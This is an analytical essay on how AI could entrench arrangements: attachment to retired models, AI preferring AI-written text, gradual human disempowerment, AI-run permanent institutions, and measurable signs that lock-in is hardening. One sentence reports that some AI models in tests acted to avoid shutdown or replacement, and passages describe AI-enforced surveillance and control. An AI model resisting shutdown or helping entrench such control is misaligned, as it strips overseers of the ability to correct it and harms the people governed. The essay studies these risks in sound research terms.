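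### AI models that people don't want to replace

An AI model can become harder to replace without anyone planning it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protests and found that 27% expressed an emotional attachment, such as treating the model as a companion. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o or objected to losing the choice.

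Some of the protest was organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 11% of about 57,000 posts as concerning collective action and another 10% as concerning users' rights and AI governance. These figures cover only the protesters. OpenAI said in early 2026 that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it withdrew the model that February. The protests probably kept GPT-4o available for about six more months.

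*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional sensitivity can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This doesn't require the model to want anything. Suppose an old model costs its developer 10 million a year to keep, and 100,000 attached users would cancel subscriptions worth 240 a year each if it were withdrawn. Withdrawing the model would save 10 million a year but lose 24 million in revenue, so the developer keeps it. If developers also train new models to please the same users, models that inspire attachment could become more common.

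AI systems may also favour AI-written text when they choose on people's behalf. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between two products, one described by a person and the other by a model. In the 2025 version, every model tested chose the product described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The bias is less clear for scientific abstracts, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's in the 2024 version.

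This could push sellers to use AI-written descriptions even if human customers like them less. Suppose AI buyers choose an AI-written description over a human-written one 85% of the time, and people do so 36% of the time. Once AI makes more than about 29% of purchases, a seller whose rival writes without AI does better by letting AI write the description. More AI-written descriptions would make it harder for anyone who writes without AI to compete, though they wouldn't by themselves make people delegate their shopping to AI.

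The preference doesn't seem to favour any one company. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the 2025 data and found no detectable tendency for models to prefer their own text over other models' text. The estimated effect was about 2 percentage points, though the data could not rule out one of up to about 4. A shared preference would entrench the use of AI rather than a particular supplier. But the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may choose differently.

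In tests, some AI models have also acted deliberately to avoid being shut down or replaced, though this doesn't show that they could stop a developer determined to replace them.

### If institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any company or AI system seizing it. Governments and businesses respond to people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, customers can stop buying and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the work and the fighting, institutions lose many of their reasons to care what people want.

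Suppose a government spends 10 on educating each child and later collects an extra 15 in taxes from that child's work. If AI does most work and the extra tax falls to 2, education no longer pays for itself. The government may still provide it because parents vote, but it has lost a financial reason to do so. Carvalho likewise expects that elites who no longer needed workers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to support a universal basic income.

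Competition makes this harder to resist, because a business that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and his co-authors also think people's losses of influence in different parts of society would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need human workers could spend their profits on changing the law, and AI-made media could change what people ask their governments for.

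One objection is that people don't need to be economically useful to have political influence. Retired people do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it discovered oil in 1969, although oil gave its government a large income that didn't depend on its citizens' wages. These are good reasons to think strong institutions could slow disempowerment. But pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needed its people to run and defend the country. No country has yet tested whether elections still constrain a government that needs neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes.

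Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the problem could remain even if AI systems reliably do what their users want and people can ask them to protect their interests, because loyal systems can still serve competing institutions. A company director's assistant could warn that replacing the staff will weaken everyone's influence, and the director could agree but go ahead because rivals are doing the same. This argument is less convincing if AI also makes agreements between rivals easier to negotiate and monitor.

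*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people might be unable to reverse the loss even if they noticed it, because institutions could no longer have the experts they would need to take decisions back. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. But these figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, and the argument assumes that institutions below a certain capacity won't pay to rebuild it. The simulations are therefore very weak evidence that the loss would become permanent, although they illustrate how it could.

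Sahoo proposes that some important decisions should always require human deliberation, even if this is slower, so that people keep the ability to make them. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful behaviour declines as AI systems need less human help, which is another reason to keep such abilities.

Gradual disempowerment could remain soft lock-in for a long time, since people would keep the legal right to vote for something else. It would become hard lock-in if officials could safely ignore how people voted, which would be easier if AI had already replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse to support those officials.

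## Could the forces that undo entrenchment run out?

Death, invention, invasion and rebellion have eventually upset almost every arrangement that people tried to preserve. If these sources of change disappeared, an arrangement could last much longer than any in history. In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

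Each source of change has historical examples. Foreign armies ended Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Authoritarian leaders die, and their successors may want something else. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Governments also fall to coups and revolutions. The table shows how each source might end, with and without a dominant institution.

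| Source of change | How a dominant institution could end it | How it could end without one |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The institution governs the whole world | Territory becomes much easier to defend than to attack |
| Ageing and death | AI systems that don't age run the institution | Medicine ends ageing |
| New technology | The institution is too far ahead for any invention to rescue its rivals | Nothing important is left to invent |
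| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and watch everybody else | People don't want to rebel |

The middle column describes hard lock-in, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that it is possible. Soft lock-in could become permanent only through something like what the right-hand column describes, and the arguments for that are much less detailed.

### A dominant institution run by AI

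Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue whatever goals those powers chose, and keep doing so for at least millions of years.

The institution would first need to remember its goals exactly. A stored AI mind could answer new questions as its makers intended, whereas a written constitution doesn't settle how its drafters would have judged a technology they never imagined. Computers can preserve the AI mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each bit in a copy independently has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. The chance that a given bit flips in two copies, making the majority wrong, is about three in a trillion. Each additional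 pair of copies makes an uncorrected error roughly 300,000 times less likely.

Copies spread around the world would also survive any local disaster. Ord put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the institution faced that same risk every century, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Its chances could be much better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

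AI systems would also do the work of soldiers and officials, so nobody could bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate. It would have to stop people from building comparable weapons or escaping into space, and perhaps from spreading certain ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would have the resources to have an AI system watch every person constantly, though they doubt it would need to. It could even hold elections and let voters change its policies, while making sure nobody abolished the elections.

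They are most confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth, because an institution that feared change could halt research and economic growth. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their original values while learning about a changing world, and they don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift.

### Four conditions for stability by default

Soft lock-in has no such institution to protect it. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default under four conditions, a combination they call "not very unlikely":

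- technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nearly all important technologies exist;
- human immortality, in the sense that people no longer die of old age;
- the ability to align AI with any goal, cheaply and stably;
- AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources and influence, whatever their ultimate goals.

**Technological maturity.** If inventions eventually run out, an arrangement's survival depends on how many major inventions are still to come, however quickly they arrive. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of ending the arrangement. The arrangement has about a 13% chance of surviving if 100 inventions remain, and about an 82% chance if 10 remain. By speeding up invention, AI could therefore undo today's arrangements sooner but make later ones last longer, since fewer inventions would be left to disrupt them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that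 AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

However, nobody knows whether inventions will run out, and this condition covers only technology. New religions and moral arguments could still change what people value. An institution could ban philosophy to prevent such arguments, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, but a free society would have to keep its values while letting anyone argue against them.

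**Immortality.** Ending ageing is probably less essential, since people could also preserve their values by designing their successors. It also wouldn't be enough by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that a population without ageing could quickly fill the space available to it and then hardly change. A population growing by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years, so births on a single planet would have to fall long before then.

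**Alignment with any goal.** People may be unable to give AI some goals because they can't state them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and too often implicit, to write down as a mathematical function. This rules out a formula, but it is a weaker objection to stable values, because the paper also argues that language models learn people's implicit values from text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise propose storing values in minds. Keeping those values fixed is the bigger difficulty, because if an AI's values consist of many habits and intuitions mixed in with its knowledge, learning something new could change them.

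Default stability also requires a better solution to this problem than enforced stability does. A dominant institution could ban AI systems it didn't trust, so its own systems could be slow, expensive and no cleverer than people. Without an enforcer, AI systems with stable values would have to compete with all other AI systems.

**Equal effectiveness.** This condition fails if some goals help AI systems gain influence more than others do. Selection could then slowly replace one set of values with another, though the result might still be predictable. Karnofsky describes a future in which military competition continues and the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings come to fill most of the galaxy. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, but it could last as long as the competition did. In that case, today's values might disappear and something else might become permanent.

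The conditions are therefore not all necessary, and even together they may not be sufficient. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't estimate the chance that all four hold. If each had an independent 50% chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a technologically mature society would have found a cure for ageing and a way to align AI if either was possible. If maturity had a 50% chance, and each of the other three had an 80% chance given that the conditions before it held, all four would hold about 26% of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show that the chance of all four holding depends heavily on how closely the conditions are linked.

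### If stars are easier to hold than to take

Defence dominance means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the advantage could be permanent between star systems. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it indefinitely, even without a world government to protect the claim. The first allocation would favour whoever was most powerful at the time if the rule was "finders keepers", or whoever was richest if governments auctioned the stars.

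Settlement of other star systems could start surprisingly early. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Each probe would carry enough information and machinery to start building an industry on arrival. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade.

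But the evidence for defence dominance is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard discussion of the question. They mainly argue that attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and that defenders could surround a star with dust, which would destroy anything that hit it at close to the speed of light.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed a war between two neighbouring galaxies, and Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the argument. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, and each side has the energy of all its stars and every technology that known physics allows. The attacker has three main weapons:

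- Lasers could deliver about $10^{35}$ watts, enough to destroy the Earth in roughly a millisecond. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but he puts the energy needed at $10^{32}$ joules.) But the attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Habitats that keep moving at random would be almost impossible to hit.
- Guided missiles could correct their aim on the way. At 90% of the speed of light, though, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders would only need to nudge them slightly off course.
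- Invading ships would have to slow down, which would make them visible. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) stresses that they would also have to carry their braking fuel. If stopping one tonne took nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker would have to accelerate ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived.

This is a fairly good argument about galaxies, provided that the defenders are prepared and have spread out, and that no unknown physics helps the attacker. It is weaker for neighbouring stars, which is where MacAskill's argument first relies on it. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4 light years away. At that distance, defenders would have less than six months' warning of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, and a laser would arrive only about eight years after the light used to aim it had left the target. Wiblin himself says that greater distances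 help the defender.

Even permanent defence dominance would be only partly soft lock-in. Owners would keep their stars by force if necessary, so the allocation of stars would be hard lock-in with many enforcers. But defence dominance doesn't stop the people inside a star system from changing their own laws or values, or from selling or giving away territory. If they were free to make these changes and never did, that part would be soft lock-in.

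Space settlement could also permanently prevent humanity from acting together, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count as a form of lock-in. If independent groups set off in different directions at close to the speed of light, no later agreement could include them all. This would be an unusually pure case of permanent soft lock-in, because distance alone would prevent cooperation, without anyone forbidding it.

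### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could start on a path to permanent rule before anyone has the technology to guarantee it. To illustrate this idea, called lock-in escape velocity, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and each period they halve the risk for the next. Their chance of never losing power is

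$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.81.$$

If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 periods. But in MacAskill's example the periods also get longer, so they could last much longer even if the risk per period never falls.

| Length of each period | Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
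|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | always 10% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on | always 10% | about 50% | about 17% |
| 10 years | 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on | 81% | 81% |

For the risk to keep falling, the leaders must keep finding and removing causes of failure, and removing one cause mustn't create others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the leaders could do this gradually. They wouldn't need all the technology or budget at the start, and could decide later exactly what to preserve. They might begin just to protect themselves, because AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that people would otherwise live through many of them.

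But if the risk levels off above zero, the leaders' chance of lasting keeps shrinking toward zero, however much the risk fell earlier. If the risk halves as before but never falls below 1% per decade, their chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 31%.

Soft lock-in can strengthen itself in a similar way without anyone planning it, as when the town hall's staff forget how to work without their AI assistant. But this probably stops sooner than a ruler's efforts would. Once the supplier has all the files and nobody remembers the old methods, staying longer adds little to the town hall's dependence, and the remaining risks to the arrangement, such as a much better rival or the supplier's collapse, don't shrink by themselves. Unplanned strengthening therefore seems more likely to secure an arrangement for a few decades than to make it permanent.

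MacAskill also sees a hopeful version of the process, in which a society could move step by step towards careful reflection instead of dictatorship. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* gives the example of the leading country pausing advanced AI development for a month, then extending the pause after deciding it needs longer.

### From feasible to likely

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century, and says his discussion of it is "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most sources of change but is less likely to end competition between societies. Competition might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend. All three would restrict what outsiders can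 do, so they are more likely to lead to hard lock-in than to soft lock-in.

Alien civilisations could upset even a perfectly stable society, because they might be stronger at first contact. Hanson expects such competition in roughly a billion years, so it is a good reason to doubt that lock-in could last forever, but it doesn't matter over a thousand years or even a million. Unknown physical events could also upset a stable society. The universe is about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries, so nobody can confidently rule out such events over the next trillion years.

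A more important doubt for the next thousand years is whether anyone would choose to make an institution permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that doing so is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could never revise. They expect disagreement between powerful groups to be a bigger obstacle than cost, since a society with AGI could be extremely rich. But AI could help rivals agree, for example by enforcing a compromise that neither side would trust the other to keep.

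MacAskill is more confident that somebody will attempt lock-in, because rulers throughout history have tried to hold on to power and suppress competing beliefs. Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in can always choose it later, while one that chooses it may never be able to reverse the decision. Over a long enough period, this asymmetry favours lock-in. The asymmetry is much weaker for soft lock-in, because people can still gradually move away from an arrangement they drifted into.

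MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. For example, it would fall by a third on average if events this century had a one in three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing. He attributes more than half of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

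This estimate is his personal judgement, not the result of a model or historical data. It also covers both enforced and unenforced arrangements. Most of the causes he describes, including AI-enforced constitutions, a single dominant power and rulers who never die, work mainly by giving somebody control. Even if his estimate is right, soft lock-in could account for only a small part of it.

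## What signs would show that soft lock-in is hardening?

If an arrangement is more likely to become permanent through hard lock-in, the people who depend on it need to notice it hardening while they can still leave. This is difficult because it can look the same from outside before and after it hardens.

Growing dependence is also easy to mistake for hardening. When a town hall's staff forget how to draft a budget, the town hall has become more dependent, but the lock-in stays soft until someone can use that dependence to keep alternatives out.

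### Seven signs and how to measure them

The table applies seven signs to the town halls.

| Sign | Soft | Hardening | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and time to switch | A town hall can move within months at a known price | Moving takes longer each year, partly because of obstacles the supplier adds | The supplier or the law prevents the move |
| Users with a working second supplier | Most could finish their work on another assistant | The supplier makes backups harder to connect, and few still work | The supplier or the law forbids backups |
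| Entry and survival of rivals | New assistants appear, and some win customers | Promising rivals keep losing access or selling out to the leader | Nobody can enter without the leader's permission |
| Refusals and exclusive terms | Contracts allow rivals' tools | The supplier reserves the right to cut off offices that use them | It cuts them off, and nobody can overrule it |
| Work during an outage | Staff do urgent work by hand or on a backup | Urgent work stops, and the supplier mentions this in negotiations | Officials obey the supplier because it can stop their work |
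| Who can change the rules | Courts and councils can, and the supplier complies | The supplier writes the standards and wins exemptions | The supplier can veto or ignore decisions against it |
| Tests of replacement | Town halls regularly run on another assistant | The supplier's terms restrict tests, and few take place | The supplier or the government forbids them |

The best way to measure how hard it is to switch is to move one department and time the move. Records of past moves also help. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code that developers changed because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring an AI model. The typical change added 6 lines to a program that only sent prompts to the model, but nearly 700 to one that relied on a model its owner had trained further. An average across all users would hide this difference. A town hall with ten years of case files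 is probably near the difficult end of the range.

Counting contracts with a second supplier overstates how many users have a usable backup. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) suggests testing the backup by temporarily removing the main model and seeing whether employees can complete the same task without requesting new access or waiting for engineers. Repeating this test each year would measure two of the signs in the table: the share of users with a working backup and whether anyone still tests replacement.

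One can count how many rivals enter each year and how many are still independent three years later. The number of entrants alone can mislead, because a leader that buys every promising rival may encourage people to start more of them. For exclusive terms, the contracts matter more than the refusals so far, since OpenAI had the right to cancel Cursor's contract before it had any reason to. To find out who can change the rules, one can record how long the supplier took to obey each decision that went against it.

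Suppose that over five years the cost of moving doubles and the share of town halls that pass the backup test falls from 60% to 20%, but the supplier has no exclusive terms and promptly obeys a court order to lower its fees. The lock-in is much deeper than before, but it is still soft. If the cost of moving stayed the same but the supplier began charging more to offices that used a rival's planning tool, the lock-in would be hardening, even if most other signs were good.

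### What happens when AI disappears for a while?

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day, usually about 2.4%, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The ban had no clear effect on these developers' total activity, or on any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

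*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of the ban, found no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Together the two studies suggest that Italian developers could still manage without ChatGPT in 2023. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone had been using it long enough to forget how to work without it. Many Italians also got round the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky think the time this took may explain the short drop in releases.

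More recent outages affected people who had used AI for longer. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new program. The number was similarly low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running traded as usual.

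A town hall that checks only whether its services keep running could therefore misjudge its dependence on AI. Benefits might go out on time during an outage even though nobody could draft next year's budget. The rebound also shows that a short outage reveals little about dependence, since people who expect the AI back by the afternoon may wait even if they could do the work themselves.

Longer periods without AI would reveal more. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without language models for four days. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards on others. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study is tiny and its participants already depended on AI, but it suggests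 a useful question to ask at a town hall, namely which tasks nobody there has ever done without AI.

A second supplier is less useful if both fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Some users may have had access for part of that time, because OpenAI fixed its first error after about half an hour and a second one appeared later. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Shared infrastructure is still a real risk. OpenAI (2026) blamed nearly seven hours of disruption that July on failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider.

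If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a failure they share, they are both down for more than nine hours a year. Anyone measuring the share of users with a second supplier should therefore also ask what the two suppliers have in common.

### Why is low switching hard to interpret?

If only 2% of town halls change assistants each year, the other 98% may be satisfied, or they may want to leave but be unable to afford it. A price rise could help show which is true. If the supplier raises its fees by 20% and 15% of town halls leave, many of those that stayed before were free to go. If still only 2% leave, even though most say they would prefer a rival, something other than satisfaction is keeping them.

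Kim's data on retired models provide a related test, because developers had to change something. Of the changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, while another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave than those whose programs hadn't. This is stronger evidence of attachment than an ordinary year without switching, but it doesn't show whether developers stayed because they were satisfied or because switching was harder, since staying often meant changing only the model's name.

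Choice screens, which ask people to pick a product instead of giving them a default, remove much of the effort of switching. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology platforms, has required them for phone browsers since 7 March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries and 43 others. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android.

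The difference probably arose because Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android mostly showed it on new devices. If 36% of Android users had a new phone and every new phone showed the screen, a 12% rise overall would mean a rise of about 33% among those who saw it. Akesson and colleagues estimate a range of 33% to 68%, because many Samsung phones may not have shown the screen.

So some people had been using the default browser only because nobody had asked them to choose. But Firefox started from a very small share on Apple devices, where it averaged fewer than a million daily users in the whole EU over the period. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data, and the study couldn't measure changes in the use of other browsers. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports six million selections on the choice screens, but the estimated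 gain was only about a million daily users, so many selections apparently didn't lead to new daily use.

*The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) is more sceptical about choice screens in general. It argues that the evidence is limited, and that people have misread a study of earlier Android screens as showing that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. This seems compatible with the Firefox result, since a small rival can double its users without taking much of the leader's share.

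### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have looked for general signs that a system is about to tip from one state to another. In a 2009 review in *Nature*, Marten Scheffer and his co-authors described one, critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks.

The earlier model of innovation, in which people sometimes make mistakes, shows why. If the new option is 6% better than the old one, it stalls at about 8% of the population. If a few more people then try it by chance, half of that increase disappears within about 1.2 rounds of reconsideration. The same recovery takes about 2 rounds if the new option is 50% better, and between 4 and 5 if it is 70% better. When the new option is about 74% better, the population no longer returns to the old state and tips to the new one. Someone who saw only how quickly small shocks fade could in principle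 notice the change coming.

Researchers usually can't time each recovery, so they use statistics that reflect it. Suppose a fraction $\varphi$ of any deviation from normal remains after one period, and random shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ keep arriving. Then

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{shock}, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

The correlation between one period and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time for half of a shock to disappear rises from one period to more than six, and the variance roughly quadruples. Researchers calculate the autocorrelation and variance over a moving window and look for a steady rise.

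The main objection is that the method can give false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, point out that researchers often test it on systems they already know to have collapsed. They simulated systems that tipped by chance, with nothing weakening them beforehand, and common warning statistics still gave an elevated rate of false positives. A system that tips by chance has typically just had an unusual run of shocks in one direction, and such a run can look like slow recovery.

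False alarms are also common when a method is set to catch most real cases. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports a simulation in which two methods had false alarm rates of 49% and 55% when they detected 90% of approaching transitions. If one arrangement in 20 is about to tip, a method with a 90% detection rate and a 50% false alarm rate will be correct in fewer than 9% of its alarms.

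Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, note that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, and that slowing down does not always lead to a shift. The convention among 20 offices described earlier gives no such warning, because nothing weakens it before it ends.

The evidence from human societies is suggestive at best. In 2021, Scheffer, the archaeologist Tim Kohler and others used tree-ring dates from building timbers to study the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest before Spanish rule. They found signs of slowing down before several major transformations. But they knew when the transformations had happened, so the prosecutor's fallacy is a concern too, and explaining a past transformation is easier than forecasting the next one. Forecasting has proved hard even for beehives, which are much easier to monitor than societies. *Critical slowing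 down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave no useful warning that honey bee colonies would collapse.

### Warning of hardening instead of collapse

Growing resistance to shocks would be a sign of hardening. It is the opposite of critical slowing down, which would suggest that the supplier might lose its customers. Suppose that after one outage 10% of town halls try a rival, and half of these are still using it eight weeks later. Five years on, a similar outage leads only 3% to try a rival, and half of those return within a week. In weekly data, the autocorrelation would have fallen from about 0.92 to 0.5, and the variance would have fallen too.

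This pattern could also mean that the assistant has improved and customers are glad to return. But if town halls return faster even as fees rise and service declines, satisfaction is an unlikely explanation. Asking the town halls why they came back would also help. "The rival was worse" suggests soft lock-in, while "our files stopped opening" suggests that someone may be blocking the exit. The statistics alone can't distinguish these explanations, and using them in reverse like this seems to be untested.

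### Rules that keep exit open

Governments can limit hardening by making it easier to leave, but a right to leave may achieve little if using it is slow. One such right is data portability, which lets customers take their data with them. The best evidence for it may come from telephones. In 2006, the economist Seán Lyons compared countries that let people keep their mobile number when changing operator. Switching rose and prices fell where the transfer took no more than about five days, but he found no clear effect where it took longer.

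The EU's Data Act requires portability for cloud services, including software used over the internet, so it would probably cover the town hall's assistant. It has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Providers can require at most two months' notice, and the move must normally take no more than 30 days, so the whole process can take as little as three months, according to PYMNTS. A ban on switching charges takes full effect on 12 January 2027, though providers may still charge proportionate penalties for ending a contract early.

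The Data Act has important gaps. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand that their data be moved. The European Commission proposed exemptions in November 2025, and lawmakers were still debating them in mid-2026. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that most custom services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025 would be exempt from the switching rules, apart from the ban on charges. Town halls with old, heavily customised assistants might then get little help, although they probably need it most.

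It is too early to know whether the act increases switching. TechRound reports that Google dropped some fees for customers who run services on several clouds at once, while Amazon said that most of its customers already paid nothing to transfer data. If Amazon is right, transfer fees probably did little to keep most customers in place. The act also can't transfer staff skills or habits to a new supplier.

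Interoperability, which lets competing products work together, reduces the network effect instead. In the earlier example, 12 of the 20 offices had to leave assistant A at the same time, and the wait for that was about 47 billion periods, partly because B couldn't open A's files. If a rule made those files readable in B, an office on B could earn 2.5 instead of nothing from dealing with an office on A. Only four offices would then have to leave together, and the wait would fall to about 63 periods. Real rules will rarely have so large an effect, but the example shows why a market leader might resist them.

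Longer notice also helps customers. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice before shutting down its retired models, and Kim found that developers made 89% of their changes away from those models after the shutdown date. For an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice, the figure was 13%. Leaving that service meant rewriting code rather than changing a model's name, which may itself have made developers plan ahead, so notice probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

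A sunset clause ends a law or contract on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so the arrangement no longer continues by default. But renewals can become routine. The American Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. If a town hall has to renew its assistant every four years and does so 95% of the time, the arrangement has a half-life of about 54 years. With a 99.9% renewal rate, it has a 78% chance of lasting a thousand years.

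### Which signs come early enough?

A sign is early enough to act on if it leaves time to build an alternative before people need it. If the town halls would need three years to set up a replacement, a refusal of access usually comes too late. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before reducing its access. It is also late when the last serious rival disappears, and if the supplier openly ignores a court order, the lock-in is probably already hard.

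Failed backup tests, or a decision to stop testing, can appear years earlier. These signs show only dependence, which may never harden, but responding to a false alarm wastes little effort because a working backup is useful in any outage. New contract clauses and exemptions from the rules are stronger evidence of the supplier's power, and they can also appear before anyone uses them. A town hall can refuse an exclusive clause much more easily when it signs the contract than after ten years of relying on the assistant.

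Outages and slow recoveries fall in between. A first outage that stops urgent work may leave time to train staff and find a second supplier, if the current supplier isn't already threatening to withdraw. But people often fail to act even on a clear warning. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their switches away from retired models after the shutdown date, which the companies had usually announced months before.
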